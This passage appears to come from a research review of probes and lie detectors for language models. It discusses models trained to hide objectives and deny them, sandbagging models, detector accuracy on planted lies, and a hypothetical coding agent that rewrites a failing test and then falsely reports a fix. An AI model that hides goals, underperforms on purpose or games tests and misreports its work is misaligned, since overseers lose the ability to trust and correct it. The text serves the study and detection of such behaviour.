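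So the edit did something specific, but it is unclear what. The edited answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, and the model may have disclosed less because those characters talk that way. Editing along the direction of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions changed disclosure by only 0.09, which could be chance, even though that probe ranked lies well in some of the other tests. The Sokoban probes for the agent's movement had the same weakness, but there the rules of the game could show that an edit had failed. Here the conclusion depends on one AI reader's judgment of one answer per scenario.

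### Quantities that a program can compute

Some properties of text can be labeled without human judgment. The best example is Gurnee and colleagues' work on line breaks, discussed above, where a program can count the characters since the last line break and work out what an edit should do.

One of their prompts has lines of at most 50 characters. The last line ends with "also called", which brings it to 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum". With a space before it, the word would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the element were tin, the line would reach only 46 and the word would fit. To change the model's count, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the original count and added the average for another count $c$:

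$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

If $c$ is 30, the line has plenty of room, so the model should write "aluminum" on the same line. The edit shifted the model's choice, and removing the six dimensions that hold the count had a large effect on its predictions only where the next token was a line break. These interventions on a general language model reading ordinary text come close to the precision of a board-game edit.

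Even with exact labels, probes that classified the count were typically off by about five characters. The researchers take this as a sign of noise in the model's own count. That explanation is more believable here than it would be for deception, because the labels can't be the source of the error.

The value of a variable in a computer program is just as easy to label. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) tests whether a transformer tracks every variable as it reads a program, with up to 26 variables holding digits from 0 to 9. The transformer was good at its task, but the best linear probe correctly predicted only 30.87 per cent of the assigned values, and the complete set of values 8.90 per cent of the time.

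The probable cause is the choice of concept. Patching experiments suggested that the transformer tracks only the variables it needs for the answer, so it would not need to store every variable at the one position that was probed. The Sudoku probes for filled digits had a similar problem.

Probes can also recover values that the model fails to give. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), six models tracked a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values present would have. But the model's ranked list of possible answers already contained what the probe found. The recovered value tended to be the model's second choice, and the probe did not beat the model's own output scores in any of the six.

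### Facts with an outside record

An atlas or a biographical database can supply labels that don't depend on the text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places and people through Llama 2 models. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name to predict latitude and longitude, or a date.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of this work on the original data, which include 39,585 places. A probe on Llama-2-7B explained 88 per cent of the variation in both latitude and longitude for places it was not trained on. Researchers accept these labels but disagree about whether such a score shows that the model has a map.

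Barenholtz compared the model with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words that tend to appear near it. No network processes the name. The average of the vectors for the words in a place's name explained 47 to 57 per cent of the variation in coordinates. This is possible because nearby places share languages, institutions and even spelling. For example, the names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising".

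A stronger comparison used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places with the same name. These explained 79 per cent of the variation, against 89 to 90 per cent for Llama-2-7B on the same places. But a rule that assigns every place the average coordinates of its country explains 96 per cent of the variation in latitude, so even a score of 88 per cent doesn't require knowing where places lie within a country.

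Llama-2-7B encodes a little information about where cities lie within countries. Its predicted and true latitudes there had a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.06 for one set of word vectors. Its typical error was about 760 kilometres, compared with 2,450 for the article vectors. But when Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probes' training data, every probe predicted that continent's coordinates worse than a constant guess at their average. If the model had a map with consistent directions, one might expect a probe trained on five continents to place cities on a sixth at least roughly. Barenholtz concludes that decoding coordinates can't establish that language models have world models, not that they lack them.

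An atlas also doesn't meet the fourth requirement, a known correct effect for an edit. If a researcher moved Oslo's stored latitude to the equator, the model might describe a hot climate, name a different country, or carry on as before because it stores information about Oslo's winters separately. The atlas provides the correct label for Oslo's latitude, but it doesn't show which of these responses would be correct.

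### Behaviours that experimenters plant

Experimenters can also train a model to have the property they want to detect. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to refuse to confess to this goal. The model also exploited biases that the training had left out. Cooney and colleagues regard this as some of the strongest evidence in the field that a model has taken on a planted goal.

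Several public collections have followed. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appears in neither its training data nor its prompt. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) adds some models that know the user's gender and others that follow an encoded instruction, all of which deny it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

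Cooney and colleagues doubted that most public models of this kind hold the beliefs they deny, so they trained 13 of their own from two Qwen models. For each behaviour, they wrote a prompt describing it, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and trained the model on these with the prompt removed. They kept only examples whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

They also tested some of the beliefs indirectly. A model with a hidden belief that the user is a woman should use feminine endings when it translates the user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. Across many such tasks, the models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the planted gender in 78 per cent of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60 per cent. In an earlier public version with a female user, the model treated the user as a man 23 per cent of the time.

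The researchers then tried four detectors on these models, and on the original models when a prompt told them to lie. One probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "Did you lie?" Another detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers. The last is a language model that judges the written reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5:

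| Detector | Lies on instruction | Planted lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge of written reasoning | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.82 |

The Apollo probe collapsed partly because of its threshold. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked most planted lies above most honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them. The judge did well partly because the researchers had kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the belief.

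### Does a planted behaviour resemble a natural one?

The usual objection to planted behaviours is that training a model narrowly on one behaviour leaves unnatural traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 such models with their originals. Even on unrelated text, an AI agent could work out from the difference in activations what the training had been about. Ordinary training mixes many aims and would leave weaker traces, so a method that finds planted behaviours may be detecting the effects of narrow training. The study recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

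Cooney and colleagues did mix in ordinary trivia questions. More importantly, most of their detectors did badly, when they should have done well if this objection were right. This is probably because a probe for lying isn't designed to detect traces of training. The objection applies more strongly to methods that compare a model with its earlier self.

The planted behaviour may also be a reflex. Smith and colleagues point out that this kind of training shapes what a model does but may not change its beliefs. If a model denies knowing the user's gender only because it has learned to produce that sentence, there is no lie to detect, and a probe that doesn't flag one is correct. One team that built sandbagging models conceded that theirs "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". For the gender models, the French translations are good evidence against a reflex, since a memorised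 denial wouldn't produce feminine endings. The written reasoning is weaker evidence, because the researchers trained the models to write it.

The most direct evidence that origin matters comes from giving a model the same secret through a prompt and through training. When a prompt told Qwen 3.5 the user's gender and instructed it to deny knowing, the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. It did clearly worse when the model had learned the secret in training. The Apollo probe was at chance even on the prompted version, so its failure had more to do with the kind of lie than with the training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that hidden behaviours were easier to uncover when they had been trained in with synthetic documents rather than demonstrations, and harder to uncover when the model had been trained more thoroughly not to confess.

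If two deliberate ways of planting a behaviour can produce such different results, a behaviour that arises by accident may differ from both. This seems a good reason to plant behaviours in more ways, since a detector that works on all of them would deserve more trust than one tested only on instructed lies. But trusting it on natural cases would still mean extrapolating, because nobody has a confirmed set of those cases to compare with.

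Smith and colleagues see some promise in agents that act as well as talk. Suppose a coding agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes, then reports that it has fixed the program, although nobody planted the behaviour or told the agent to lie. Researchers can check the report against the edited file, which contradicts it. The file can't show whether the agent meant to mislead anyone or had only learned that passing tests earn a reward.
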